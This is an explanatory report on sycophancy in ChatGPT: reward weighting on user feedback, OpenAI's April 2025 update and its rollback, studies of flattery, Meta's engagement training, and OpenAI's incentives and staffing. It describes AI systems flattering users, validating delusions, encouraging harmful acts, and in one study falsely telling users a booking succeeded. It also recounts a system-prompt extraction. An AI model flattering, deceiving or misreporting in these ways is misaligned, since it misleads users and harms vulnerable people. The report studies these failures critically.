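They suspect that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the message also judges the replies, because someone with a false belief will tend to prefer a reply that agrees with it. They haven't tested this, but LUPO meets that condition, since ChatGPT's users always judge replies to their own messages.

### How much feedback is too much

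OpenAI combines user feedback with other reward signals, and the weight given to user feedback can determine whether an honest or a flattering reply gets the higher reward. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the main reward signal, which is meant to track accuracy and helpfulness, gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If user feedback carries a share w of the total weight, the honest reply scores 1.0 − 0.7w and the flattering reply 0.6 + 0.3w, so the flattering reply scores higher when w is above 0.4.

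| Weight of user feedback | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The flattering reply scores higher than the honest one when user feedback has more than 40% of the weight. Feedback has an effect well before that point, because the honest reply's lead is 0.4 − w, where w is the weight on feedback. If a model starts out equally likely to give either reply and is trained at β = 5, it ends up flattering 12% of the time with no user feedback. With 20% of the weight on feedback, it flatters 27% of the time, even though the honest reply still scores higher.

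A company can also cross the line without noticing. If engineers add three signals with 15% of the weight each, and all three happen to favour what users like, together they carry 45% of the weight, even though each change looked modest in testing. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its failed April 2025 update, saying that a new thumbs-up signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't disclose the weights.

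An obvious fix is to subtract a penalty from the flattering reply's score. At 50% weight, a penalty of 0.10 makes the two replies equal. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of this type, set just high enough to stop training from making the model more agreeable, changes the rest of its behaviour as little as possible. The penalty applies only when the reply agrees with a user who is wrong, so the company needs a way to detect this during training. That is feasible for questions about capital cities, but it would have been much harder for Brooks's mathematics, and a quarrel with a spouse may have no agreed answer. The researchers warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

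### Do users really prefer flattery?

The calculation depends on users rewarding flattery, and the best-known evidence that they do comes from Cheng and colleagues. In October 2025 the team reported two experiments with 1,604 people, and the version published in Science in March 2026 added a third, bringing the total to 2,405. In the experiment closest to ordinary use, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was GPT-4o with a hidden instruction to treat the person's conduct as either reasonable and justified or the opposite.

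People who got the approving version rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They were also 25% more certain that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In the added experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from another person. Participants trusted a supposed human more than an AI, but flattery affected their judgment about equally in both cases.

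The preference for flattery over ordinary honesty could be smaller than 13%, because people were choosing between a chatbot that backed them and one instructed to find them at fault. Most honest advice lies somewhere in between. The researchers say they left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as approval. However, the sycophantic chatbot also beat a neutral one in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues.

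Participants also rated flattering and non-flattering chatbots as equally objective, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). One reason may be that the models rarely told users outright that they were right. When asked about a man who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, one model called his actions "unconventional" and attributed them to a wish to understand the relationship. If users don't notice flattery, the company can't detect it from their thumbs-up clicks.

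Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta have since argued, in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), that the preference for agreeable replies is weaker than people assume. They scored how agreeable each reply was in three public collections of human choices between replies, using an automated grader that matched human labels about 92% of the time. The share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable reply exceeded the share in which they chose the less agreeable one by 10.6 points among paid crowdworkers, 8.6 points among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and only 1.5 points among annotators recruited across five countries. In all three collections, the two replies most often tied on agreeableness, and much of the preference was for replies that agreed with people who were correct.

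These averages are modest but still give some cause for concern. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the Chatbot Arena votes, close to the 60% in the example above. When the user had made a wrong claim about a moral or personal matter, the gap in Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 among the crowdworkers and −2.3 in the five-country group. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own questions, as ChatGPT's users do, so the larger gap there fits the conjecture about self-rated messages. However, the three groups also differed in their instructions and in the questions they saw.

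Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found sources of sycophancy other than users' choices. They trained a small model with an automated judge whose grading rules emphasised qualities such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained under rules that played those qualities down. Adding a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models. So a company could stop training on clicks and still have a sycophantic chatbot, particularly if the chatbot remembers its users.

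### What happens when a company trains on feedback

In November 2024, before OpenAI's failed update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues gave an early warning in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had other language models play the users of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, and give it thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The researchers retrained the chatbot on this feedback, collected more, and repeated the process. In one setting, the simulated users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as using drugs or stealing, and after a few rounds the chatbot gave it. In another, the chatbot tried to book travel with a tool that returned an error. It learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, because they couldn't see the error and rewarded good news.

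Most real people wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging a relapse, so the researchers ran a version in which only 2% of users did. The chatbot picked out those users from hints in their background descriptions, encouraged them to relapse, and gave everybody else sensible advice. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't distinguish this model from the original. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, reduced the harm only slightly but improved the test scores. Having another model filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk users out of the trip.

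The study used only simulated users who were designed to be exploitable, so it can't show how often this happens in a product. The model is also small and old. But the 2% result points to a weakness in A/B tests that doesn't depend on the model. These tests compare averages over large groups, so a change that pleases most people but badly harms a few will look like an improvement.

The fullest public account of engagement training with real users comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. These characters are for entertainment and company, so they are a different product from ChatGPT, and the paper states that its goal is to increase engagement. Meta measured engagement in week-long A/B tests, usually with about 10% of traffic on each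 side. "Breadth" was the average share of periods in which a person used the characters, and "depth" was the average amount of use among people who used them at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch improved on the one before, by as much as 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share that sounded preachy fell from about 25% to under 18%. Many users would call both changes improvements, and neither is the same as sycophancy, but none of the main metrics that Nie and colleagues list measures whether the characters had begun to agree with false beliefs. The seventh version was also less capable than the general model Meta had started from, scoring 50.5% against 68% on a hard mathematics test and 66.6% against 86% on a programming test.

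Meta was more cautious than OpenAI about direct feedback from users. Its engineers tried five signals, including thumbs-up clicks and whether a person wrote again within ten minutes, and found them noisy. They used two of them to select training examples, and took their main reward from trained annotators who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Relying on annotators probably filters out accidental clicks, but it still rewards the model for engagement.

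The twelfth version failed its A/B test. Meta had pushed it so hard towards its reward that, 70.7% of the time, the reward model scored its replies higher than those of the previous version. The usual rate is 50% to 65%. Real users liked it less. It overused emojis, and depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The test caught the excess because it annoyed users, and would have missed one that they enjoyed.

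### Code orange and code red

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model with GPT-5, which validated users less. In October Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all staff. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing four employees with access to the company's internal messages, report that he wrote of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

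The 5% target is among the stronger pieces of evidence about OpenAI's priorities because it was written down, four people described it, and it came with a diagnosis linking weak usage to the safer model. But the target includes no method for reaching it, and faster replies or better image generation would count towards it as much as a more flattering tone. OpenAI had also raised an alert over sycophancy that spring, so it didn't use alerts only for growth.

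The second alert came on 1 December, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT. He also delayed work on advertising, according to two reports based on his memo or on people who knew of it: Goldman (2025), *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, which relies on the news site The Information, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), which had its own sources. The Journal also reported that he wanted to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks. According to Goldman, OpenAI was spending cash quickly and counting on raising another $100 billion. Delaying a source of revenue at such a time suggests that Altman valued ChatGPT's popularity above quick income.

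The Journal also quotes the memo's plan to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". In the newspaper's reading, Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on user feedback and could now benefit from it. The quotation is brief, and "better use" might mean giving the signals more weight, or it might mean cleaning the data, for example by ignoring clicks in conversations about someone's mental health. Bloomberg Law reported that Altman hadn't said exactly which fixes should come first. The memo does show that OpenAI's chief executive still saw user feedback as a way to win users back, seven months after it had contributed to an embarrassing failure.

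### What OpenAI says it optimises for

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told The New York Times that the company builds ChatGPT to help users reach their goals, and tracks whether they return as a sign that the product is useful. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, two months before the Code Orange, OpenAI said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It added that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked, and announced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

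There is a good argument for using return rates and user feedback. A person who gets a correct answer about a lab result has a reason to come back, so usefulness raises the return rate. OpenAI has pointed out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a company that ignored this feedback would fix fewer faults.

Giving up time spent as a measure would limit the pull towards marathon sessions, but OpenAI says in the same statement that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits matter more here, because Cheng and colleagues found that flattery increases people's desire to return. A daily count of users barely registers someone who settles a tax question in four minutes and comes back next spring, even though he has been served well. If he instead came back every evening to hear that his colleagues were plotting against him, he would be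 counted every day.

On training, OpenAI wrote that after the failed update it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving how it measures usefulness over the long term, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". This distinction is right and partly meets what critics ask for. The statement would be more useful with details that outsiders could check, such as how much weight user signals now carry, whether OpenAI excludes signals from conversations about health or relationships, and what its long-term measure is. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell whether the "better use of user signals" that Altman asked for in December strengthened or weakened the August change.

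### Advertising and growth

OpenAI delayed advertising only briefly and began testing it in ChatGPT in February 2026. In her resignation essay for The New York Times, which DT Next reprinted, Zoë Hitzig said she didn't consider advertising immoral, since AI is expensive to run and the best subscriptions cost $200 or more a month. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements, place them below the answers and keep them from influencing what ChatGPT says. Hitzig expected the first version to keep these promises but worried about later versions, because the company was "building an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She compared OpenAI with Facebook, which promised users control over their data and votes on its policies, then gradually dropped or weakened both.

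Advertising can make heavy use more valuable to a chatbot company. A subscriber pays the same for ten messages a month as for a thousand, and OpenAI has to pay for the computing power each message uses, so a company that relies on subscriptions has some reason to want people to finish quickly. Once it can show an advertisement beneath an answer, extra conversations can earn enough to cover their cost. This matters even if the advertisements never influence the answers, because a chatbot that people like to confide in lets the company show more of them.

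Hitzig notes that OpenAI has a principle against this too, which forbids optimising engagement solely to earn more from advertising. Because of the word "solely", a target like October's 5% would satisfy the rule as long as somebody could also give competition with Google as a reason. She suggests three ways to reduce the pressure: charging businesses extra to subsidise free users, giving an independent board binding power over how the company uses conversations for advertising, or putting users' data in a trust or cooperative with a duty to act for them. She is predicting the effect of incentives, and her essay offers no evidence that advertising has already made ChatGPT more flattering. If advertising does have that effect, one sign would be a growing difference in tone between the versions with and without advertisements, which outside researchers could test by sending both the same questions.

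The pressure to grow hasn't eased since the two alerts. ChatGPT missed OpenAI's target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Subscribers kept cancelling, and some people inside the company worried about whether it could support its infrastructure spending. By June OpenAI had also filed to go public, at a valuation eWeek put at a trillion dollars. If it lists, shareholders would ask about user numbers every quarter, and a manager who proposed a less agreeable ChatGPT would have to explain any drop to them.

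Some of this pressure discourages flattery. Anthropic took sales from OpenAI in early 2026 as it gained ground among programmers and businesses. A programmer whose chatbot praises broken code finds out when the program fails to run, so agreeing too readily can lose a customer in that market. Someone who asks whether he was right to stop speaking to his brother may never learn that the chatbot was wrong to agree with him, and he may well give its answer a thumbs-up.

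## The April 2025 ChatGPT update: a launch decision examined

In late April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update, which it withdrew within days. This is the decision that outsiders can follow most closely. OpenAI published a postmortem on 2 May 2025, and almost seven months later Hill and Valentino-DeVries reconstructed the same events for The New York Times, largely from staff who spoke anonymously. The postmortem is an admission by the company, but OpenAI chose what to leave out. The article fills some of the gaps, though readers have to take many of its details on trust.

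In both accounts, expert testers had doubts about the update, users in a trial liked it, and OpenAI sided with the users. The accounts differ on how clearly the testers had described the problem.

### How OpenAI chose HH

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe, to improve it at science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. Staff narrowed these to a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so flattery would not have counted against a version at this stage.

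OpenAI then A/B tested the shortlisted versions on some of its users. A version that staff came to call HH was the clear winner. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its own account, OpenAI wrote that the people who tried the model seemed to like it and listed "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but didn't mention that HH had raised the return rate. The omission matters because a higher daily return rate is a growth result as well as a sign of satisfaction, and by then OpenAI was paying close attention to return rates.

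Before the full release, the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, gave HH its "vibe check". A member of the team told the reporters that HH felt off because it pushed too much to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. The team had spent years making ChatGPT warmer, so it was unlikely to object to friendliness in itself.

The accounts may differ on whether the vibe check came before or after the A/B test. The reporters put it after, while OpenAI's list of review steps has the A/B test last. If the reporters are right, the testers were objecting to a version that had already won the A/B test, which is harder than objecting beforehand. If OpenAI followed the order of its list, it tested HH on live users when its experts already had doubts.

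OpenAI described the final decision as a choice between good test results and "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the model and admitted a week later that this was the wrong decision. Nick Turley oversaw the update, but neither account names the person who approved it.

### What the testers had said

In the postmortem, OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing". Some testers worried more about a change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

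Both statements could be literally true. A tester might have noted a change in tone in a formal review and complained of flattery in the Slack channel, and OpenAI's sentence covers only the hands-on testing. The employees' memories may also have become more definite over the following months, as "sycophancy" became the common word for the whole affair. OpenAI wrote the postmortem sooner after the events, but while under heavy criticism.

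If the employees are right, OpenAI released a model that its own specialists had said was breaking a published rule. If the postmortem is the more complete account, the decision-makers had only a vague complaint to go on. Even then they had some reason to investigate, because OpenAI concedes there that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Someone who knew about those discussions and heard that the new model's tone had changed and felt wrong could have asked whether it had become more flattering. The messages in the Slack channel, with their dates and the names of those who read them, would probably settle the matter, and the plaintiffs' lawyers could ask for them.

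### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Altman announced the update on X, writing that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". The company later said it had expected the change to be subtle and so hadn't proactively announced it, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's post. It also admitted that its release notes had included too little information.

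Complaints started at once. One user asked, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Other reports were more alarming. In one collected by Georgetown Law, a user wrote of having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) describes how the Fortune reporter noticed the change in her own work. ChatGPT called her outline "absolutely pivotal" and praised her instincts, which she enjoyed until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate.

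By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions given to a chatbot before each conversation, because this takes effect much faster than replacing the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Altman wrote on Tuesday afternoon that the rollback was complete for free users and would take a little longer for paying users, Fortune reported.

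A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked ChatGPT into revealing its system prompt before and after OpenAI changed it. By his account, the old prompt included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included instructions to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Text extracted this way may not be exact, but it fits a remark by Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

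The prompt was probably a smaller part of the problem than the training. The teams that work on ChatGPT met in a "war room" on Monday, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and concluded that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's postmortem also attributes the problem to changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

One likely reason the public hated a model that the trial group had liked is that trial participants saw only the replies they received, and a single compliment is pleasant. Once HH was public, people could compare screenshots and see that ChatGPT was calling everybody a genius. The people who complained online, whom Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as OpenAI's "most vocal users", may also have been a minority. Nobody outside the company knows how daily use changed over those four days. OpenAI may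 have withdrawn a model that most of its users were still enjoying, which would count in its favour.

### Back to a version that also flattered

OpenAI restored GG, a version it had first released in late March. In its postmortem, the company described GG as an earlier version "with more balanced responses". GG was more balanced than HH, but Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying, and GG was one of those updates.

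Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, without saying who told them, that GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding, and that OpenAI didn't want to lose them by reverting to an earlier version. If this is right, the return to GG shows more about OpenAI's priorities than the launch of HH does. OpenAI could say it hadn't recognised the problem when it launched HH, but it restored GG around the time its chief executive said publicly that the model flattered people, and kept it for the sake of its other abilities.

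The choice can reasonably be defended. OpenAI needed a replacement within hours, and staff knew GG's faults after a month of public use. A less capable model also does harm, for instance when someone asks it to check a dose or a contract. Because OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, it may not have been able to say how much less the pre-March version flattered people. By contrast, it had scores for the gains in maths and coding, which would have made them easier to defend internally.

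That defence is more convincing for a Sunday night in April than for the following months. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher who studies sycophancy, told Goldman that small fixes might help but that a full solution would probably need bigger changes to how companies train models. An instruction in the system prompt is a small fix. Steven Adler warned in the same article that telling a model not to flatter people may teach it only "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious".

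Anthropic later tested OpenAI models available to developers in June 2025 and found some sycophancy in GPT-4o and every other model it tested except o3, which was built for step-by-step reasoning. Developers' versions lack some of ChatGPT's instructions and filters, so the result doesn't directly apply to what the public was using.

The return to GG also changes how the cases of Adam Raine and Allan Brooks look. HH, the April update, came too late to affect Raine and was withdrawn before Brooks's spiral began. If both were using the default model, and OpenAI hadn't replaced it again by May without announcing it, then Raine was using GG in his last two weeks or so and Brooks was using it throughout his spiral. Both cases are therefore relevant to OpenAI's sycophancy problem, which was not limited to the April update.

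GG also raises a problem for OpenAI's explanation. The company wrote that its main reward signal "had been holding sycophancy in check" until the April changes weakened it. If GG was already too sycophantic in March, something in the earlier training had also been failing, and the postmortem doesn't discuss it.

### A rule without a test

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already told them not to be sycophantic. It said that the substance of a factual answer shouldn't change with the user's phrasing, and that on matters of opinion the model should behave like "a firm sounding board" and avoid handing out praise.

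The factual rule can be tested almost as written. In 2023 Anthropic researchers compiled 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanic activity forms mountains. A tester can use a list like this to ask a chatbot about each misconception twice, once neutrally and once adding a line such as "I'm fairly sure it's only volcanoes", then count how often the second answer shifts toward the user's mistaken belief.

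The computing would cost very little. Asking 266 questions in two versions, three times each to reduce the effect of chance, produces about 1,600 answers, or roughly 480,000 tokens at 300 tokens an answer (a token is a word or part of one). OpenAI was charging outside developers about $10 per million tokens of GPT-4o's output, so the run would cost less than $5. Using another model to grade the answers might add a dollar or two. The main expense is staff time, because somebody has to write good questions and decide what score is too high.

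A researcher had already described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022 and made part of it public. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was still working on its own tests in April 2025. OpenAI wrote that it had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, that weren't yet part of its launch process.

Adler, who led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities before he left, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) whether a test would have caught HH. The answer isn't obvious. The misconceptions test measures whether a model gives up facts under pressure, so a model could pass it and still praise a bad business idea, such as a soggy cereal café. HH also generally did well on OpenAI's stored tests of chat performance and personality. To catch HH, a test would have needed to present bad business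 plans, reckless decisions and unwarranted suspicions, and check whether the model said what was wrong with them. One way is to show the model the same plan twice, first as the user's own and then as a stranger's, and compare its verdicts.

Even a good sycophancy test wouldn't have stopped the launch by itself. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025), a post on an academic statistics blog, points out that signals about a model's general behaviour did not block launches at the time. A poor score would have given the doubters a number to weigh against HH's rise in daily return, but the people in charge could still have gone ahead.

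The Model Behavior team's lack of power to refuse a launch probably mattered more than OpenAI's lack of a test. If the team had had that power, OpenAI would presumably have kept HH inside the company until the team was satisfied, even without the test.

In *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued for roughly that power. If the testers collectively say that something is wrong, he wrote, those who want to launch should have to persuade them, and nobody should launch before finding out what the testers have noticed. The main difficulty is that hunches are often wrong. If testers had called four of the previous five updates "slightly off" and nothing bad had followed, overruling them again would look sensible. OpenAI hasn't published that history, so outsiders can't tell whether the company ignored a reliable warning. But Mowshowitz's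 weaker demand, to find the reason for the testers' concern first, would delay a launch by perhaps a few days, and neither account mentions anything that made 25 April a deadline.

### What the A/B test couldn't see

OpenAI admitted that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to detect sycophancy. The size of such tests is also a problem, because the worst harm from a flattering chatbot is rare and a small test can miss it.

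OpenAI has said only that a small number of people tried HH. The best available guide to the rate of serious harm is OpenAI's later estimate that 0.07% of weekly users had possible psychosis or mania. This figure is rough, and Georgetown Law (2025) points out that OpenAI didn't describe its method in detail.

In a group of 100,000 people, 0.07% is 70. If a new version doubled that to 140, the increase would be far too large to be chance, since the count would normally vary by only about eight either way. But a test would reveal the increase only if someone counted these cases, and OpenAI's A/B tests measured only feedback and use. If the 70 extra people became absorbed in their conversations and came back every day, they would have slightly raised the return rate, so the harm might even have looked like an improvement.

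A group of 5,000 people would include three or four in crisis, or about seven if a new version doubled the rate. But even with the old version, chance alone would produce seven or more in about one week out of fifteen. If OpenAI compared two groups of this size, the version with double the rate would show no more cases than the other about one time in six. A test this small could not establish which version was more dangerous, even if every case were counted correctly.

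| People in each group | Crises expected with the old version | With a version that doubles the rate | Could a careful count show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3 or 4 | 7 | No |
| 100,000 | 70 | 140 | Yes |

Detecting smaller increases takes much larger groups. To detect a 20% rise reliably, a company would need about 700,000 people in each group. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the two groups together would have been only about 0.28% of them. But a larger trial exposes more people to a version that might hurt them, which is a good reason to keep trials small and find problems in other ways.

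A company running a trial could count flattery instead of crises, because flattery is far more common. In 2026 Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in real conversations where people asked its chatbot Claude for personal guidance. As quoted by Willison (2026), the classifier found it in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. At a rate of 9%, a sample of 5,000 such conversations would contain about 450 sycophantic ones. If a new version raised the rate to 12%, the count would rise to about 600, an unmistakable increase. So a trial much too small to show a change in crises can still be large enough to show a change in the behaviour that may contribute to them. OpenAI could have done something similar in 2025, since its research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already used classifiers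 of this kind.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI made six promises about its launch process in the postmortem, and said separately that it was adding sycophancy tests. Outsiders can check some of these much more easily than others.

| Promise | What would show that OpenAI kept it | Can outsiders see this? |
|---|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before a launch | A published score, and the score needed to pass | Yes, if OpenAI publishes them |
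| Approve behaviour explicitly for each launch, and stop a launch over it if necessary | A delayed or cancelled update, with the reason | Seldom |
| Invite some users to try updates early | An open invitation | Yes |
| Give more weight to expert testers | A list of their objections and what followed | No |
| Improve stored tests and A/B tests | The new measures and the size of the groups | Only if OpenAI publishes them |
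| Test models against the Model Spec | Results for each of its rules | Only if OpenAI publishes them |
| Announce even subtle updates, with known limitations | Release notes | Yes |

The second promise is the most important. OpenAI committed to stopping launches based on its testers' judgement "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", which is almost exactly the situation it faced with HH. Mowshowitz, who was otherwise harsh about the postmortem, accepted that this was at least a form of the veto he wanted, but was astonished that OpenAI didn't already have such a rule. Companies rarely announce that they have abandoned an update, so the promise could be working well without outsiders knowing. A published sycophancy score would show that OpenAI tests for it, but not that a bad result can stop a launch.

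Other promises leave OpenAI a good deal of discretion. It said it planned to invite users to early trials "in some cases", so it could hold none for a particular update without breaking that promise. Mowshowitz added that an early trial is itself a release, and that the company should hold one only if the model is already fit for the public.

Three months after the rollback, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes, with no technical details, and hadn't arranged independent verification of them. Later evidence is more favourable on at least one point, since the simulated deployment that OpenAI described in 2026 goes well beyond the stored questions that HH had passed.

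The company also kept a promise from its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, to let users choose from several default personalities. By late 2025 they could choose a chatbot that was "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". This change is easy to verify, but it probably also increases usage, so it is weak evidence about how OpenAI weighs usage against harm. It may not do much for people at risk, because someone absorbed in a grand theory may well prefer the friendly version.

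Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, thought that using thumbs-up data in training at all was risky. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, wrote that the company's use of user feedback in training would "inevitably lead to further issues like this one". Mowshowitz looked in OpenAI's postmortem for a commitment to stop using clicks as a reward and found none. The company had said only that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, so Altman wasn't breaking a company promise when he asked for "better use of user signals" that December.

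OpenAI also did not promise to contact people who had talked to HH. In its postmortem, it acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and that this could raise safety concerns about mental health. In July, Georgetown Law was still asking how the company had notified the people who received those replies. A user who took HH's advice seriously that weekend and didn't follow technology news may never have learned that OpenAI had withdrawn the model.

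## Staff, computing power and testing time

The Model Behavior team, which objected to HH and lost the argument, had roughly 14 researchers, TechCrunch reported in September 2025. By then OpenAI had hired thousands of people, many of them, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, from large technology companies that try to keep users at a screen. Even if OpenAI had only 2,000 employees, the team would have made up about 0.7% of them.

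Outsiders often have no better evidence of a company's priorities than how it divides its staff, computing power and testing time. But counts of people, chips and testing days are easy to misread, and OpenAI publishes few of them.

### What a headcount leaves out

OpenAI uses the word "safety" for several largely unrelated jobs, including those done by its publicly known teams. According to Tech Brew, Altman told The New Yorker in 2026 that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

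| Team | Main work | Connection to flattery or delusions |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment (July 2023 to May 2024) | Controlling future systems far more capable than people | Very little |
| Preparedness | Catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons | Very little |
| Investigations | Fraud, foreign influence operations, child exploitation | None in early 2025 |
| Safety Systems | Safety of current models | Protecting vulnerable users, by June 2025 |
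| Model Behavior | ChatGPT's tone | Objected to HH |

A company that hired biologists and fraud investigators could truthfully announce that it had doubled its safety staff, even if it reviewed no more conversations like Allan Brooks's than before.

A headcount also leaves out authority. Doubling the Model Behavior team to 28 researchers wouldn't have given it a veto over HH.

Team names are also an unreliable guide to staffing. In August 2025 OpenAI moved the Model Behavior team into its larger Post Training team, and the team's leader, Joanne Jang, left to start a new project inside the company. Someone tracking teams by name would record a closure, but the researchers may have gained influence over how much the chatbot flatters users, because engineers set the reward signals in post-training.

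The end of the Superalignment team is easier to interpret, because many of its members left. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. By August, Fortune (2024) could name eight more researchers who had left the company, including John Schulman, one of its founders.

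### Who worked on belief reinforcement

There is no full public count of the people at OpenAI who have worked on sycophancy or delusional spirals. Outsiders have only a few facts from different months.

In early 2025, probably nobody at the company had the job of finding users in a spiral. The investigations team searched for fraud, foreign influence and, because the law requires it, child exploitation material. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it wasn't yet looking for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The team's size therefore made no difference to people like Brooks.

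OpenAI did have some safety staff working on a related question in autumn 2024, when they studied how ChatGPT affects users' emotional lives with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. OpenAI had never studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before, and one researcher described the work as going into the dark to see what they would find.

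After the failed April update, OpenAI raised an internal alert over sycophancy and moved staff to the problem. This is good evidence that the company committed people to it, since they presumably stopped doing other work. But the public doesn't know how many people moved, what work they left or how long they stayed. Brooks's spiral began soon after the rollback, so the extra staff had little time to help him.

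In June, Johannes Heidecke, who heads Safety Systems, gave colleagues a presentation on making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. Afterwards, people wrote to him or came up to him at lunch to say how much the work mattered, and some offered to help. Their response suggests that more people wanted to do this work than were assigned to it.

In the October 2025 blog post with the 0.07% estimate, OpenAI also said that more than 170 outside mental health clinicians had helped improve ChatGPT's replies. This is the largest number OpenAI has given for this kind of work, but it is not a staff count. If each clinician gave ten hours, the total would be 1,700 hours, about what one full-time employee works in a year. Clinicians don't attend launch meetings, but their hours may be very useful because they know things that engineers don't.

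The same month, OpenAI announced a council of eight outside experts on wellbeing. The company planned to ask the council how erotic conversations might affect users, but Altman had already said that adults would soon be able to have them. Because the council would give its opinion after that announcement, it would have less influence than one employee who could delay the launch.

### The 20% pledge

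The best documented promise of resources at any AI company is OpenAI's pledge, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" on the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The New Yorker later reported that this computing power could be worth more than a billion dollars.

Less than a year later, Kahn reported in Fortune that OpenAI had never kept the promise. He cited half a dozen people who knew the team's work and spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or shares. By their account, the team got an ordinary computing budget, reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more capacity between reviews, but managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

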